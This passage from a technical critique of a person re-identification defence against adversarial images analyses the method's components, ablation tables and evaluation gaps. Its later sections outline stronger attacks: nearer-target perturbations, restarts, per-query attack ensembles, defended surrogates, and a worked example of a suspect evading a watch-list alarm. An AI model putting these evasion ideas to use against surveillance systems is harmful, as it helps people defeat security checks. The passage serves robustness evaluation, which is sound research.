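where $n_{i,c}$ is the number of pictures of person $i$ from camera $c$. Suppose someone has 18 pictures, 13 from one camera and one from each of the other five. The main camera's share is 72%. The person has three pictures per camera on average, so the program would generate three for each of the other cameras, and the main camera's share would fall to 39%.

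The generator has to learn what a person looks like from the same pictures that were already too few or too similar. If all five pictures show someone from the front, it can only guess from other people whether they carry a backpack. A correct guess adds variety, but if the guess is wrong, the encoder gets a picture of somebody else under this person's label. Zhou and colleagues show examples of the generated pictures but do not measure how often the pictures show the right person. They also say the generator takes only the identity as input, although the rule about cameras requires control over the camera too.

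The paper supports its claim that the method reduces bias by comparing how much clean mAP varies between people on Market-1501. The standard deviation is 18.78 points after ordinary training, 23.40 after metric adversarial training and 22.74 with the full method. The improvement over adversarial training is small, and it may not be due to the generated pictures, since the full method combines all four parts.

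The larger spread after adversarial training is also weaker evidence of bias than it seems. The mean per person fell from 84.13% to 66.10%, and scores cannot exceed 100%, so they have less room to vary when the mean is high. For a mean of $m$, the largest possible standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(100-m)}$, which is 36.5 points after ordinary training and 47.3 after adversarial training. In all three models, the measured spread is about half of this maximum.

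### Perturbations of varying strength

The rescaling step takes the image $\hat{x}$ that FNA produced, enlarges its perturbation by a factor $\gamma$, and mixes the result with the clean image $x$:

$$x_{temp}=x+\gamma(\hat{x}-x),\qquad x_{adv}=\omega x+(1-\omega)x_{temp}.$$

Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$x_{adv}=x+(1-\omega)\,\gamma\,(\hat{x}-x).$$

The program uses $\gamma=1.5$ and draws $\omega$ at random between 0.3 and 0.8, so the final perturbation is 0.3 to 1.05 times the original. This scales FNA's training budget of 5 to between 1.5 and 5.25. If FNA raised a colour value by 4, the encoder trains on a value 1.2 to 4.2 higher.

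Zhou and colleagues call this step "farthest negative extension softening", but it rarely extends a perturbation. The factor exceeds 1 only when $\omega$ is below one third, which happens in one draw in 15. It averages 0.675, equivalent to a budget of about 3.4. The model therefore trains mostly on weaker attacks than the baseline does, yet it is more resistant to attacks with a budget of 8.

One possible reason is that the perturbations vary in strength, which was also the idea behind DAS, the earlier method that varies the training budget. Another is that weaker perturbations interfere less with learning to tell people apart, which would also explain why clean mAP rises from 67.20% to 68.29%. A model trained with a fixed budget of 3.4 would help to separate these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues do not report one.

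The paper's explanation is that metric attacks take their steps in fixed directions, which makes the attacked images too similar, and that scaling corrects this. But scaling multiplies every colour change in an image by the same number, so it doesn't change the direction. Two neighbouring video frames that receive nearly the same perturbation will still have nearly the same pattern after scaling, only at different strengths.

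The two formulas for scaling and mixing appeared earlier in *Adversarial Vertex Mixup* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2020), which used them to train image classifiers, with a mixing weight anywhere between 0 and 1. That paper combined them with softened labels to stop a classifier from overfitting to the attacks used in training. Zhou's group does not cite it. The group's addition is a small change to the labels that takes the furthest identity into account.

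### Softened labels that are slightly firmer

The identity classifier usually learns from targets that give the right person less than 100%, a technique known as label smoothing. Write $\phi(y,\lambda)$ for a target that gives the right identity $y$ a share $\lambda$ and divides the rest equally among the others. The target for a rescaled image is

$$y_{adv}=\omega\,\phi(y,0.9)+(1-\omega)\,\tau\bigl(\phi(y,0.95),\,0.01\bigr).$$

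The operation $\tau$ moves one percentage point from the correct identity to the furthest one, which FNA pulled the feature towards. With 750 training identities and $\omega=0.5$, the correct identity gets 92%, the furthest gets 0.51%, and the others get 0.01% each.

Despite their name, these labels are more certain than the ones they replace. They give the right person a share of 90.8% to 92.8%, while Zhou and colleagues use 90% in ordinary and standard adversarial training. The share is highest for the strongest perturbations, although one would expect a more heavily altered picture to get a less certain label.

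The extra share for the furthest person conflicts slightly with the aim of invariance. If an encoder gives a clean image and its attacked copy exactly the same feature, the classifier must output the same probabilities for both, so it cannot meet one target of 0.01% for the furthest person and another of 0.51%. At this size, both the conflict and any benefit from the extra share are minor. The rescaling probably accounts for most of this part's gain, though no experiment tests the rescaling without the new labels.

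### Making clean and attacked features hard to tell apart

The discriminator $D$ takes a feature and outputs the probability that it came from a clean image. It learns by minimising

$$L_D=-\mathbb{E}_x[\log D(f(x))]-\mathbb{E}_{x_{adv}}[\log(1-D(f(x_{adv})))].$$

The encoder minimises the negative of the discriminator's loss, $L_E=-L_D$, together with the identity and triplet losses. If the discriminator outputs 0.9 for clean features and 0.2 for attacked ones, $L_D$ is 0.33. If it cannot distinguish them, its best output is 0.5 for every feature, and $L_D$ is $2\log 2$, or about 1.39. Training updates the two networks in turn and should ideally end with the discriminator in this second state. Zhou and colleagues do not report how close their discriminator came to it.

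If the discriminator can only guess, the clean and attacked features look alike as collections, but the features of individual images may still have changed. Suppose every clean picture of person A has the feature 0, every clean picture of person B has the feature 1, and the attack swaps the two values. With equal numbers of pictures of each person, the clean and attacked collections are both half zeros and half ones, so no discriminator can do better than chance. Yet an attacked picture of A now matches B's gallery pictures exactly, and every search with an attacked picture returns the wrong person.

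The identity losses have to prevent such swaps. If an attacked image of A has B's feature, the classifier assigns it to B, so the cross-entropy loss is high. The baseline already trains with this loss on attacked images, so the discriminator has to contribute something else.

It can close a gap in the triplet loss. In Zhou and colleagues' equations, this loss appears to compare clean images only with clean ones and attacked images only with attacked ones. A shift that moves every attacked feature by the same amount would leave the loss unchanged, but it could still disrupt a search, which compares an attacked query with a clean gallery.

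Suppose A's clean feature is (0, 0) and B's is (0.3, 0.4), and the attack adds 0.5 to the second entry of both. The two features are 0.5 apart both before and after the attack. But A's attacked feature is 0.5 from A's clean feature and only 0.32 from B's, so a search with A's attacked picture ranks B first. The shift would not affect the identity classifier's output if the classifier gave the second entry no weight. A discriminator would easily detect the shift, because the second entry is at most 0.4 in the clean features and at least 0.5 in the attacked ones. Training the encoder against the discriminator would then push it to remove the shift.

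A more direct way to achieve this is to pick the triplets from clean and attacked images together, as Yang and colleagues do in MetaDefense. Another is to add a loss on the distance between each image and its own attacked copy, which would also rule out swaps because it matches individual images instead of collections. The ablation does not include such a loss, so it does not show whether the discriminator is the better choice.

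### Earlier discriminators for image classifiers

*Adversarial Feature Desensitization* (Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues, 2020) used discriminators for the same purpose in image classification, but with a separate one for each class. In the example with A and B, a discriminator that receives only features of A would get zeros from clean pictures and ones from attacked pictures, and would learn the difference at once. The encoder is therefore penalised when an attack swaps the features of two classes.

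This safeguard matters more in their method because the method applies the classification loss only to clean images. It would be hard to use in re-ID, where each discriminator would have only a few pictures of one person to learn from. Zhou's group keeps the identity losses on attacked images, which is a more practical way to keep each person's features stable.

Bashivan's group justifies its method with a bound from the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model that learned from one kind of data performs on another. In simplified notation, the bound on a classifier's error under attack is

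$$e_{adv}\le e_{clean}+\tfrac{1}{2}\Delta+c .$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how well the best classifier of a certain kind could separate clean from attacked features, and $c$ depends on the features but not on the classifier. Lowering $\Delta$ therefore lowers the bound on the error under attack only if $c$ does not rise enough to offset it. When A and B swap places, the clean error and $\Delta$ are both 0 but the error under attack is 100%, so $c$ must be at least 1 and the bound guarantees nothing. A discriminator that ignores identity cannot detect this case.

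The two methods also differ in how strongly a confident discriminator affects the encoder. Suppose the discriminator gives every clean feature a 0.99 probability of being clean and every attacked feature a probability of 0.01. For each image, the loss $L_E$ then changes at a rate of only 0.01 with the discriminator's raw output, the number it converts into a probability. The encoder therefore gets almost no guidance when its clean and attacked features are easiest to separate. Bashivan and colleagues instead minimise $-\log D$ for attacked images, which changes at a rate of 0.99 in the same situation.

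Zhou's method also multiplies $L_E$ by 0.001 in the total loss, so the term can only slightly influence the encoder. Its gain of about two points under FNA on Market-1501 is therefore surprisingly large.

Some methods of this kind keep the information about whether an image was attacked. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) describes an image classifier that separates the features that attacks change from those they do not. Its discriminator can distinguish clean from attacked images, so the system can send each to a different classifier, and the paper reports almost no loss of accuracy on clean images. A surveillance operator might also want this signal as a warning, which an encoder with perfectly invariant features could not provide.

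### A trial update within one batch

The meta-learning part uses the same kind of trial update as MetaDefense, but takes the data for both the update and its test from one batch. Zhou and colleagues split each batch 3 to 1. In a batch of 64 pictures, they use 48 and their attacked copies for the trial update, then test it on the other 16 and their attacked copies. They expect the resulting features to work for people outside the training set.

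For this to imitate a meeting with new people, the test part has to show people who are missing from the trial part. The paper gives the ratio of the split, but neither its text nor its pseudocode mentions separating identities. A batch holds four pictures of each of 16 people, so there are several possibilities:

- If the program puts each person's four pictures next to one another and cuts the list at three quarters, 12 people are in the trial part and the other four are in the test part.
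- If it divides the pictures at random, about 11 of the 16 people will be in both parts on average.
- If it takes one picture of each person for the test, all 16 are in both parts. The triplet loss would then have no second clean picture of anyone to use as a positive.

Only the first of these splits supports the claim about new people, and it only loosely imitates meeting them. Anyone in the test part is likely to have been in the trial part of an earlier batch, so after a few passes through the data nobody is new to the model. Both parts also use the same cameras, whereas MetaDefense tests each trial update on computer-generated pictures from a second dataset. Both parts use rescaled FNA perturbations, so this step does not test the model on an unfamiliar attack either.

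Zhou and colleagues also argue that the trial update makes training smoother by penalising curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes. In the one-weight example from the previous section, the step size was 0.1 and the second derivative of the training loss was 2, so the test gradient was multiplied by $1-0.1\times 2=0.8$. With a second derivative of 6, it would be multiplied by 0.4. The trial update thus gives the test pictures less influence where the training loss curves sharply. This is not the same as moving the model to a flatter region, and the paper does not report the curvature of any trained model.

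Meta-learning may raise clean mAP on Market-1501 by one point simply because it adds clean images to the training. The losses in the meta-learning step include clean images as well as attacked ones, while Bouniot and colleagues train only on attacked images. This explanation assumes that the baseline follows their practice.

### What each part adds

Zhou and colleagues added each part to the baseline separately, then combined all four. The table gives mAP, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 on Market-1501. The attacks have a budget of 8, and "single guide" is Bai and colleagues' iterative attack.

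| Training | No attack | FNA | SMA | Single guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric adversarial training | 67.20 | 28.38 | 45.38 | 33.97 |
| With generated pictures | 66.96 | 29.85 | 45.82 | 35.32 |
| With the discriminator | 67.81 | 30.34 | 48.10 | 35.70 |
| With meta-learning | 68.24 | 29.48 | 46.91 | 35.09 |
| With rescaling and new labels | 68.29 | 30.98 | 49.25 | 37.16 |
| All four parts | 68.50 | 31.99 | 50.13 | 37.61 |

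Every part helps under every attack, and only the generated pictures lower clean mAP, by a quarter of a point. Under FNA, the generated pictures alone add 1.5 points, the discriminator 2.0, meta-learning 1.1 and rescaling 2.6. These gains total about 7 points, but the parts combined add only 3.6. Their benefits therefore overlap, perhaps because several of them add variety to the training or limit overfitting in similar ways.

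Rescaling alone provides almost three quarters of the full gain under FNA. The other three parts together add only one more point, and they require a generator, a second network and an update that takes more computation. The paper does not test the full method with one part removed at a time, so any one of the other three might contribute nothing once the rest are in place.

Differences of about a point may also be due to chance. Zhou and colleagues ran every experiment three times and report the best result, but they don't say how much the three runs differed. If repeated runs typically vary by half a point or more, the ablation cannot establish which parts contribute more.

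The evidence for the full method's gain is stronger, because the gain also appears at other batch sizes. The next table gives mAP (%) on Market-1501 under FNA.

| Batch size | Metric adversarial training | All four parts | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 30.72 | 33.43 | 2.71 |
| 64 | 28.38 | 31.99 | 3.61 |
| 128 | 25.49 | 27.76 | 2.27 |
| 256 | 23.12 | 26.59 | 3.47 |

The full method is better in all four rows. But reducing the baseline's batch size from 64 to 32 adds 2.3 points, more than the generated pictures, the discriminator or meta-learning adds on its own.

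### A puzzling result on Duke

The ablation on DukeMTMC-reID is harder to interpret. The table again gives mAP in per cent with an attack budget of 8.

| Training | No attack | FNA | SMA | Single guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metric adversarial training | 54.47 | 23.76 | 40.40 | 27.04 |
| With generated pictures | 55.15 | 24.82 | 39.44 | 30.10 |
| With the discriminator | 54.55 | 25.38 | 38.67 | 30.75 |
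| With meta-learning | 54.88 | 25.12 | 38.65 | 30.11 |
| With rescaling and new labels | 54.81 | 25.20 | 40.18 | 30.23 |
| All four parts | 55.29 | 26.02 | 40.74 | 31.23 |

Under FNA, the pattern resembles that on Market-1501. The parts' separate gains add up to 5.5 points, but combining them gains 2.3. The discriminator helps most here, followed by rescaling, so which part helps most depends on the dataset.

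Under SMA, each part alone scores 0.2 to 1.8 points below the baseline, but all four together score 0.3 points above it. The parts might offset one another's harm, but nothing in their design suggests how.

The single-guide results suggest another explanation, which is that the baseline model may have happened to be unusually weak under this attack and unusually strong under SMA. Any other model would then look better under this attack and worse under SMA. This would explain why four very different changes to the training all raise mAP by nearly the same amount, between 3.1 and 3.7 points. With a budget of 10, the pattern under SMA partly disappears, as the discriminator and rescaling score above the baseline while the generated pictures and meta-learning stay slightly below it. More runs of the baseline would settle the question.

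### More stable features or a more accurate model?

mAP under attack can rise because the features move less or because the model was better at finding people to begin with. The share of clean mAP that survives the attack gives a rough indication of which it was. The next table compares the baseline with the full method under FNA, at a budget of 8. It gives mAP in per cent, with the surviving share in brackets.

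| Network and dataset | Clean, baseline | Clean, full method | FNA, baseline | FNA, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Market-1501 | 67.20 | 68.50 | 28.38 (42%) | 31.99 (47%) |
| ResNet-50, Duke | 54.47 | 55.29 | 23.76 (44%) | 26.02 (47%) |
| ResNet-50, CUHK03 | 19.55 | 23.99 | 4.39 (22%) | 6.05 (25%) |
| ResNet-50, MSMT17 | 18.78 | 23.38 | 8.67 (46%) | 10.58 (45%) |
| ResNet-101, Market-1501 | 69.64 | 70.18 | 30.25 (43%) | 32.11 (46%) |
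| ResNet-101, Duke | 56.52 | 57.39 | 24.68 (44%) | 26.60 (46%) |

On Market-1501 and Duke, clean mAP changes little and the share of it that survives an attack rises by two to five percentage points, so the features seem somewhat more stable. On MSMT17, that share does not rise, and the whole gain under FNA comes from better accuracy on clean images. Under SMA on MSMT17, the full method scores slightly lower than the baseline, 13.62% against 13.92%, although it scores 4.6 points higher without an attack.

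The gain on Market-1501 is 1.9 points with ResNet-101, about half the gain with ResNet-50. Much of the difference comes from ResNet-101's stronger baseline, since the two full models score almost the same, at 32.11% and 31.99%.

Zhou and colleagues use two sets of images to show invariance. They do not test it directly by measuring how far each attacked feature moves from its clean position and comparing this with the distances between people. The first set projects the features onto a plane, where attacked images of the same person form tighter clusters with the full method than with the baseline. Such projections distort distances, so they cannot show how far a feature moved. The second set consists of heatmaps that mark the regions with the most influence on the model. Under attack, the full method's regions follow the outline of the body more closely than the baseline's, but the examples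 cover only two people from each dataset.

### The price in training time

With the full method, one pass through the Market-1501 training images takes 545.5 seconds, compared with 328.5 with metric adversarial training and 20.7 with ordinary training. On Duke, the times are 627, 420.5 and 25.5 seconds. All 120 passes on Market-1501 take the full method about 18 hours on one graphics card, about seven more than metric adversarial training.

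Each pass takes 66% longer on Market-1501 and 49% longer on Duke, though Zhou and colleagues describe the increase as insignificant. These times presumably exclude training the diffusion model and generating its pictures, which happen beforehand.

The baseline was trained for seven fewer hours than the full method. That time could have been used for more attack steps per image, or for a smaller batch size, which gives more updates. Halving the batch size already achieves almost two thirds of the full method's gain under FNA, so the advantage of the four parts could be noticeably smaller with equal training time.

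## How far can the reported robustness figures be trusted?

Zhou and colleagues present the dual-invariant defence as a large advance on earlier ones. On Market-1501, with a ResNet-50 under the FNA attack at a budget of 8, it reaches 31.99% mAP, compared with 12.70% for DAS, the adversarial training method with a varying budget. But they took the figures for earlier defences from Wei and colleagues' paper introducing DAS instead of running those tests themselves. The table gives mAP in per cent.

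| Defence | Who ran it | Market, clean | Market, FNA | Duke, clean | Duke, FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline adversarial training (Bai and colleagues) | Wei and colleagues | 76.85 | 0.30 | 69.56 | 0.10 |
| Online adversarial training (Bouniot and colleagues) | Wei and colleagues | 69.69 | 8.57 | 57.29 | 7.47 |
| DAS | Wei and colleagues | 69.79 | 12.70 | 59.04 | 11.15 |
| Metric adversarial training | Zhou and colleagues | 67.20 | 28.38 | 54.47 | 23.76 |
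| Dual-invariant defence | Zhou and colleagues | 68.50 | 31.99 | 55.29 | 26.02 |

The dual-invariant defence leads DAS by 19.3 points on Market-1501, but Zhou's group's baseline already leads DAS by 15.7 points without any of the new parts. On Duke, the baseline accounts for 12.6 points of the 14.9-point lead. This baseline is online training with FNA, which is in principle the method of Bouniot and colleagues, yet it scores more than three times as high as that method does in the borrowed figures. Even the model that Zhou's group trained on class attacks scores 26.18%, twice as much as DAS. Most of the lead must therefore come from differences between the two sets of experiments other than the new parts.

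### Where the gap could come from

Zhou and colleagues built their models with the FastReID software library and their attacks with the AdverTorch library. They used images of 384 by 128 pixels and batches of 64, and divided the learning rate by 10 every 20 epochs. They do not list these settings for the figures they borrowed.

Zhou and colleagues' set-up probably produces a better model even without a defence. The borrowed figure for an undefended ResNet-50 is 78.49% mAP, while their own undefended model averages 84.13% in a chart of accuracy per person, apparently on the same dataset. The chart's figure is averaged over people and mAP is averaged over queries, but for their adversarially trained model the two differ by only about a point.

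Batch size probably cannot explain the whole gap. The baseline does worst under FNA with batches of 256, and even then it is ten points above DAS. Image size could raise or lower robustness, because a larger image gives the attacker more colour values to change but also gives the encoder more detail to learn from.

Another possibility is that the borrowed online model was trained against a weaker attack than the Zhou baseline was. That would explain why it is more accurate on clean images and much less accurate under attack. The test attacks may also differ, for example in their step size or choice of guides. The near-zero scores of undefended models would not reveal such a difference, because weak and strong versions of FNA would both produce them.

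Running the same attack code on both groups' trained models would show whether the gap comes from the models or from the attack. Zhou's group has released its code, which makes this easier. Until someone runs that test, the full method's 3.6-point gain over the group's own baseline is a better estimate of how much the new parts add than its 19.3-point lead over DAS.

Results on a second network, APNet, do not help resolve the question. The dual-invariant defence reaches 37.39% mAP under FNA on Market-1501, compared with 14.14% for DAS, but the paper does not report a result for the group's own baseline under the same conditions. The APNet results for Duke also probably contain a copying error, since all 14 numbers for median smoothing are identical to those for both filters combined.

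### Defences missing from the comparison

The comparison leaves out two re-ID defences from 2022. The supplement by Zhou and colleagues describes one of them, the colour and outline defence of Gong and colleagues, but does not test it. The main paper mentions a defence that uses virtual data. This description fits MetaDefense by Yang and colleagues, but the paper cited for it is about an attack.

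The published numbers cannot be compared because the tests differ too much. The next table gives the lowest mAP (%) under white-box attack that each group reported on Market-1501, at the stated budget or the nearest equivalent.

| Defence | Budget | Attack | Clean | Attacked | What the attack targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouniot and colleagues | 5 | FNA, 15 steps | 69.95 | 16.76 | the defended model |
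| Gong and colleagues | 5 | single guide, 15 steps | 70.3 | 27.8 | the defended model, apparently without its scaling step |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | MetaAttack | 75.5 | 31.7 | probably an undefended model |
| Zhou and colleagues | 8 | FNA, 16 steps | 68.50 | 31.99 | the defended model |

MetaDefense and the dual-invariant defence score almost the same under attack, but the first result probably comes from a fixed perturbation and the second from one made for each query on the defended model. The scores therefore do not show which defence is more robust.

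A defence's reported robustness can depend heavily on how it is tested. Offline adversarial training seemed to give nearly complete protection until Bouniot and colleagues attacked the defended model itself, and Wei and colleagues later confirmed that the defence fails. No one appears to have independently replicated the dual-invariant defence.

### What a stronger test would include

At test time, the dual-invariant defence is just an encoder, with no filter or detector in front of it. FNA uses the gradient through the whole encoder, so the lack of a special adaptive attack is less worrying here than for defences that clean the image. Raising the perturbation budget from 8 to 10 lowers mAP from 31.99% to 24.80%, and white-box attacks do far more damage than perturbations from other models. Both results are evidence against gradient masking.

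The attack may still be too weak. FNA pulls a query towards the furthest identity, which works well when the attacker can move the feature far. On a defended encoder the feature moves less, so a closer target might be more effective.

Suppose a query's feature is at (0, 0), the correct match at (0, −0.3), the nearest wrong person at (0.5, 0) and the furthest person at (0, 1.4). The attacker can move the query by 0.2. Moving it towards the furthest person puts it at (0, 0.2), where the correct match is 0.50 away and the nearest wrong person 0.54, so the correct match still ranks first. Moving it towards the nearest wrong person puts it at (0.2, 0), where the distances are 0.36 and 0.30, so the wrong person ranks first. This second attack might harm rank-1 more than mAP, because the correct person's other pictures would remain fairly close to the query. It would also differ more from the attacks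 used to train the defended model, which pull towards the furthest person in each batch.

More computation could also strengthen the attack. Zhou and colleagues use 16 steps and do not report using restarts, which repeat the attack from different random starting points and keep the most harmful result. FNA with 15 steps took 310 seconds for all the Market-1501 queries on the graphics card that Bouniot and colleagues used in 2020. At that speed, ten starts of 100 steps each would take about six hours, less than it takes to train the defence once.

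A test should also score each query under whichever attack lowers its average precision most. Suppose FNA leaves two queries with average precisions of 10% and 50%, while SMA leaves them with 40% and 20%. Each attack gives an mAP of 30%, but an attacker who picks the stronger attack for each query lowers it to 15%. The published tables average each attack separately, so the combined score could be below 31.99% without any new attack. Zhou's group cites a 2020 paper by Croce and Hein that evaluates robustness with an ensemble of attacks in this way, but does not adapt the idea to distances between features.

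The reported scores are also the best of three runs, which makes small differences hard to interpret. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best of three would on average be 0.85 points above the mean, and two equally good methods would often differ by about a point. The full method's 3.6-point gain would probably be too large to come from this variation alone, but one-point gains would not. The paper does not say which score was used to choose the best run. Choosing it by the test score under attack would make every figure slightly too high.

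Finally, the tests perturb only the query images, although someone hiding from a search would have to alter the gallery images. Bai and colleagues attacked gallery images in 2019, so an existing method could be used to test this.

### Can a guarantee replace the attacks?

Testing against an attack, however strong, can only show that the worst case is at least as bad as the measured result. A certified defence instead proves that no perturbation below a certain size can change the model's output. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) gave such a proof for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Their method classifies many copies of an image, each with different random noise added, and returns the class chosen most often. A small perturbation can only slightly change how often each class is chosen, so it cannot overturn a clear majority.

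A retrieval system has no classes to vote on. Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022), in *RetrievalGuard*, therefore average the features of the noisy copies:

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\bigl[f(x+z)\bigr],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The averaged feature $g$ cannot change abruptly, even if $f$ can, because two nearby images produce largely the same noisy copies. Write $m$ for the margin by which the nearest correct image is closer than the nearest wrong one, measured with $g$. The first result stays correct if the query's feature moves by less than $m/2$, as in the condition $b-a>2r$ from the section on invariance. For features of length 1, the proof then covers every perturbation whose Euclidean length is below

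$$R=2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac{m}{8}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With a margin of 0.4, $R$ is about $0.25\sigma$. The largest conceivable margin is 2, which gives about $1.35\sigma$.

These lengths are small compared with those of attacks on re-ID. A perturbation that changes all 147,456 colour values of a 384 by 128 crop by 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 12. The noisiest setting that Wu and colleagues tested was $\sigma=1$, where the standard deviation of the noise equals the whole range from black to white. Even with the largest conceivable margin, the guarantee at that setting would cover changes of only up to 0.9/255 per value if the attacker altered every value. More noise would extend the guarantee but obscure the image even further.

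The computation is slow as well. RetrievalGuard uses 100,000 noisy copies to estimate each averaged feature, and its guarantee holds with 99% confidence. One image took about three minutes on an Nvidia Tesla P40 graphics card, so the 19,732 gallery images of Market-1501 would take 41 days on the same card. The method can handle the length of re-ID features. To account for estimation error, it subtracts an allowance from the margin, and this allowance grows only from about 0.07 to 0.08 when the feature has 2,048 entries instead of 128.

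Wu and colleagues name re-ID as an application, but tested their method on pictures of products, birds and cars. Their guarantee also covers only the first result, so it does not extend to mAP. Certified retrieval is possible in principle, but this version is far from covering the perturbations used in re-ID tests, and none of the re-ID defences compared above offers a guarantee.

### Perturbations from other models

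An attacker without access to the defended model must rely on transfer. Zhou and colleagues generated FNA perturbations on six undefended surrogate models and applied them to their defended ResNet-50 models. The table gives mAP in per cent at a budget of 8.

| Surrogate | Market, baseline | Market, full method | Duke, baseline | Duke, full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 67.20 | 68.50 | 54.47 | 55.29 |
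| ResNet-18 | 65.21 | 66.93 | 53.16 | 53.82 |
| ResNet-50 | 64.01 | 65.79 | 53.27 | 53.98 |
| ResNet-101 | 64.83 | 66.54 | 52.90 | 53.61 |
| OSNet | 65.28 | 67.02 | 53.10 | 53.86 |
| APNet | 64.83 | 66.56 | 53.42 | 54.16 |
| Vision transformer | 60.54 | 62.65 | 50.65 | 51.41 |

Under these attacks, the baseline loses between two and seven points on Market-1501. The full method leads it by 1.7 to 2.1 points, but it already leads by 1.3 points on clean images. On Duke, its lead is slightly smaller under attack than on clean images. The new parts therefore add little resistance to transferred perturbations, which ordinary metric adversarial training already handles well in this test.

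The table has no undefended target for comparison, so it does not show how harmful these perturbations are without a defence. FNA fits each perturbation closely to the surrogate and includes no step designed to help it transfer.

Bian and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they used AP-Attack, which they designed to transfer, against a model with the adversarial training of Bouniot and colleagues. They also tested two image-processing defences: random resizing and padding, and JPEG compression. The next table gives mAP in per cent at a budget of 8. The undefended model is BOT on Market-1501, and the image-processing defences apparently protect the same model.

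| Attack | Undefended BOT | Adversarially trained ResNet | Random resizing | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4 | 69.6 | 84.6 | 83.8 |
| MetaAttack, additive part | 26.3 | 67.1 | 67.8 | 57.9 |
| MisRank | 46.3 | 56.1 | 43.3 | 51.2 |
| MUAP | 42.9 | 53.6 | 48.5 | 57.4 |
| AP-Attack | 22.0 | 39.0 | 26.6 | 27.8 |

In tests by Bian and colleagues, AP-Attack removed 44% of an adversarially trained model's mAP without access to that model. In the tests by Zhou's group, the largest loss on a defended ResNet-50 was about 10%. The two groups used different defended models, but the choice of attack probably accounts for much of the difference, because older attacks did less damage than AP-Attack to the model Bian's group tested.

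An attack's strength against undefended models does not reliably predict its strength against defended ones. Of the three older attacks, the additive part of MetaAttack does the most harm to the undefended BOT model but the least to the adversarially trained model. Random resizing and JPEG compression also remove much of this attack's effect, but they raise mAP under AP-Attack by only about five points.

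All the surrogates in these tests were undefended. A defended surrogate might resemble a defended target more closely, because adversarial training makes both less sensitive to the same faint details. In the weighted-sum encoder, raising the share of weights that agree in sign from 55% to 75% would make a transferred perturbation five times as effective. Real models may behave differently, but an attacker could easily try a defended surrogate, since training one with the full dual-invariant method takes about 18 hours on one graphics card using the released code. Tests with such surrogates would show how much of the apparent protection depends on the attacker using an undefended one.

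### Unfamiliar cameras and a larger dataset

Most of the scores above come from models trained and tested on the same camera network. An operator who installs a ready-made model usually has no labelled pictures from their own cameras. Zhou and colleagues simulate this by training on one dataset and testing on another, and also report results on MSMT17 and CUHK03. The table shows the full method's scores, in per cent, with a ResNet-50 and FNA at a budget of 8.

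| Training and test data | Undefended, clean mAP | Defended, clean mAP | Defended, mAP under FNA | Defended, clean rank-1 | Defended, rank-1 under FNA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-1501, then Duke | 15.08 | 19.07 | 6.17 | 34.69 | 12.88 |
| Duke, then Market-1501 | 25.18 | 21.87 | 7.87 | 50.12 | 21.91 |
| MSMT17 | 48.10 | 23.38 | 10.58 | 49.78 | 26.65 |
| CUHK03 | 42.98 | 23.99 | 6.05 | 21.57 | 4.00 |

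The model trained on Market-1501 has 6.17% mAP under attack on Duke, compared with 4.47% for the baseline. That is a relative gain of more than a third, but an operator would hardly notice it, because the right person ranks first in about 13 of 100 searches instead of 11.

The defence can raise or lower accuracy on clean images. It raises the accuracy of the model transferred from Market-1501 to Duke, perhaps because adversarial training makes the model rely less on details specific to the Market-1501 cameras. But it lowers the accuracy of the model transferred from Duke to Market-1501, so the benefit is not reliable.

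On MSMT17, the defence more than halves clean mAP. Without an attack, an undefended system ranks the right person first in 77 of 100 searches, and the defended system does so in 50. Under the FNA attack, the undefended system almost never ranks the right person first, and the defended system does so in about 27 of 100 searches. An operator who expects few attacks would give up many correct results every day for a system that still fails in most attacked searches.

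An operator can look past the first result, so it would be useful to know the share of searches that return a correct picture among the first 20, which is about as many as someone might check. The paper reports only mAP and rank-1 for these conditions. With scores this low, an operator could at best use the ranking to choose pictures to check, and a missing match would be no evidence that someone had not passed the cameras.

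Many real systems also work differently from the benchmarks. *Adversarial Open-World Person Re-Identification* (Li, Wu and Zheng, 2018) describes a typical use in which the gallery is a watch-list of a few people, such as suspects, and most people who pass the cameras are not on it. Each passer-by's picture is a query, so a test that perturbs only queries corresponds to someone on the list trying to avoid recognition.

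Such a system needs a distance threshold to decide when to raise an alarm, and mAP does not measure how well that threshold works under attack. Suppose the system raises an alarm below a distance of 0.5, and a new picture of a suspect is normally 0.4 from the suspect's picture on the list. An attack that increases this distance to 0.55 prevents the alarm. If everyone else on the list is at least 0.8 away, the suspect still ranks first, and the average precision remains 100%. Raising the threshold to 0.6 would catch the suspect again, but would also raise an alarm for every stranger whose picture comes within 0.6 of anyone on the list.
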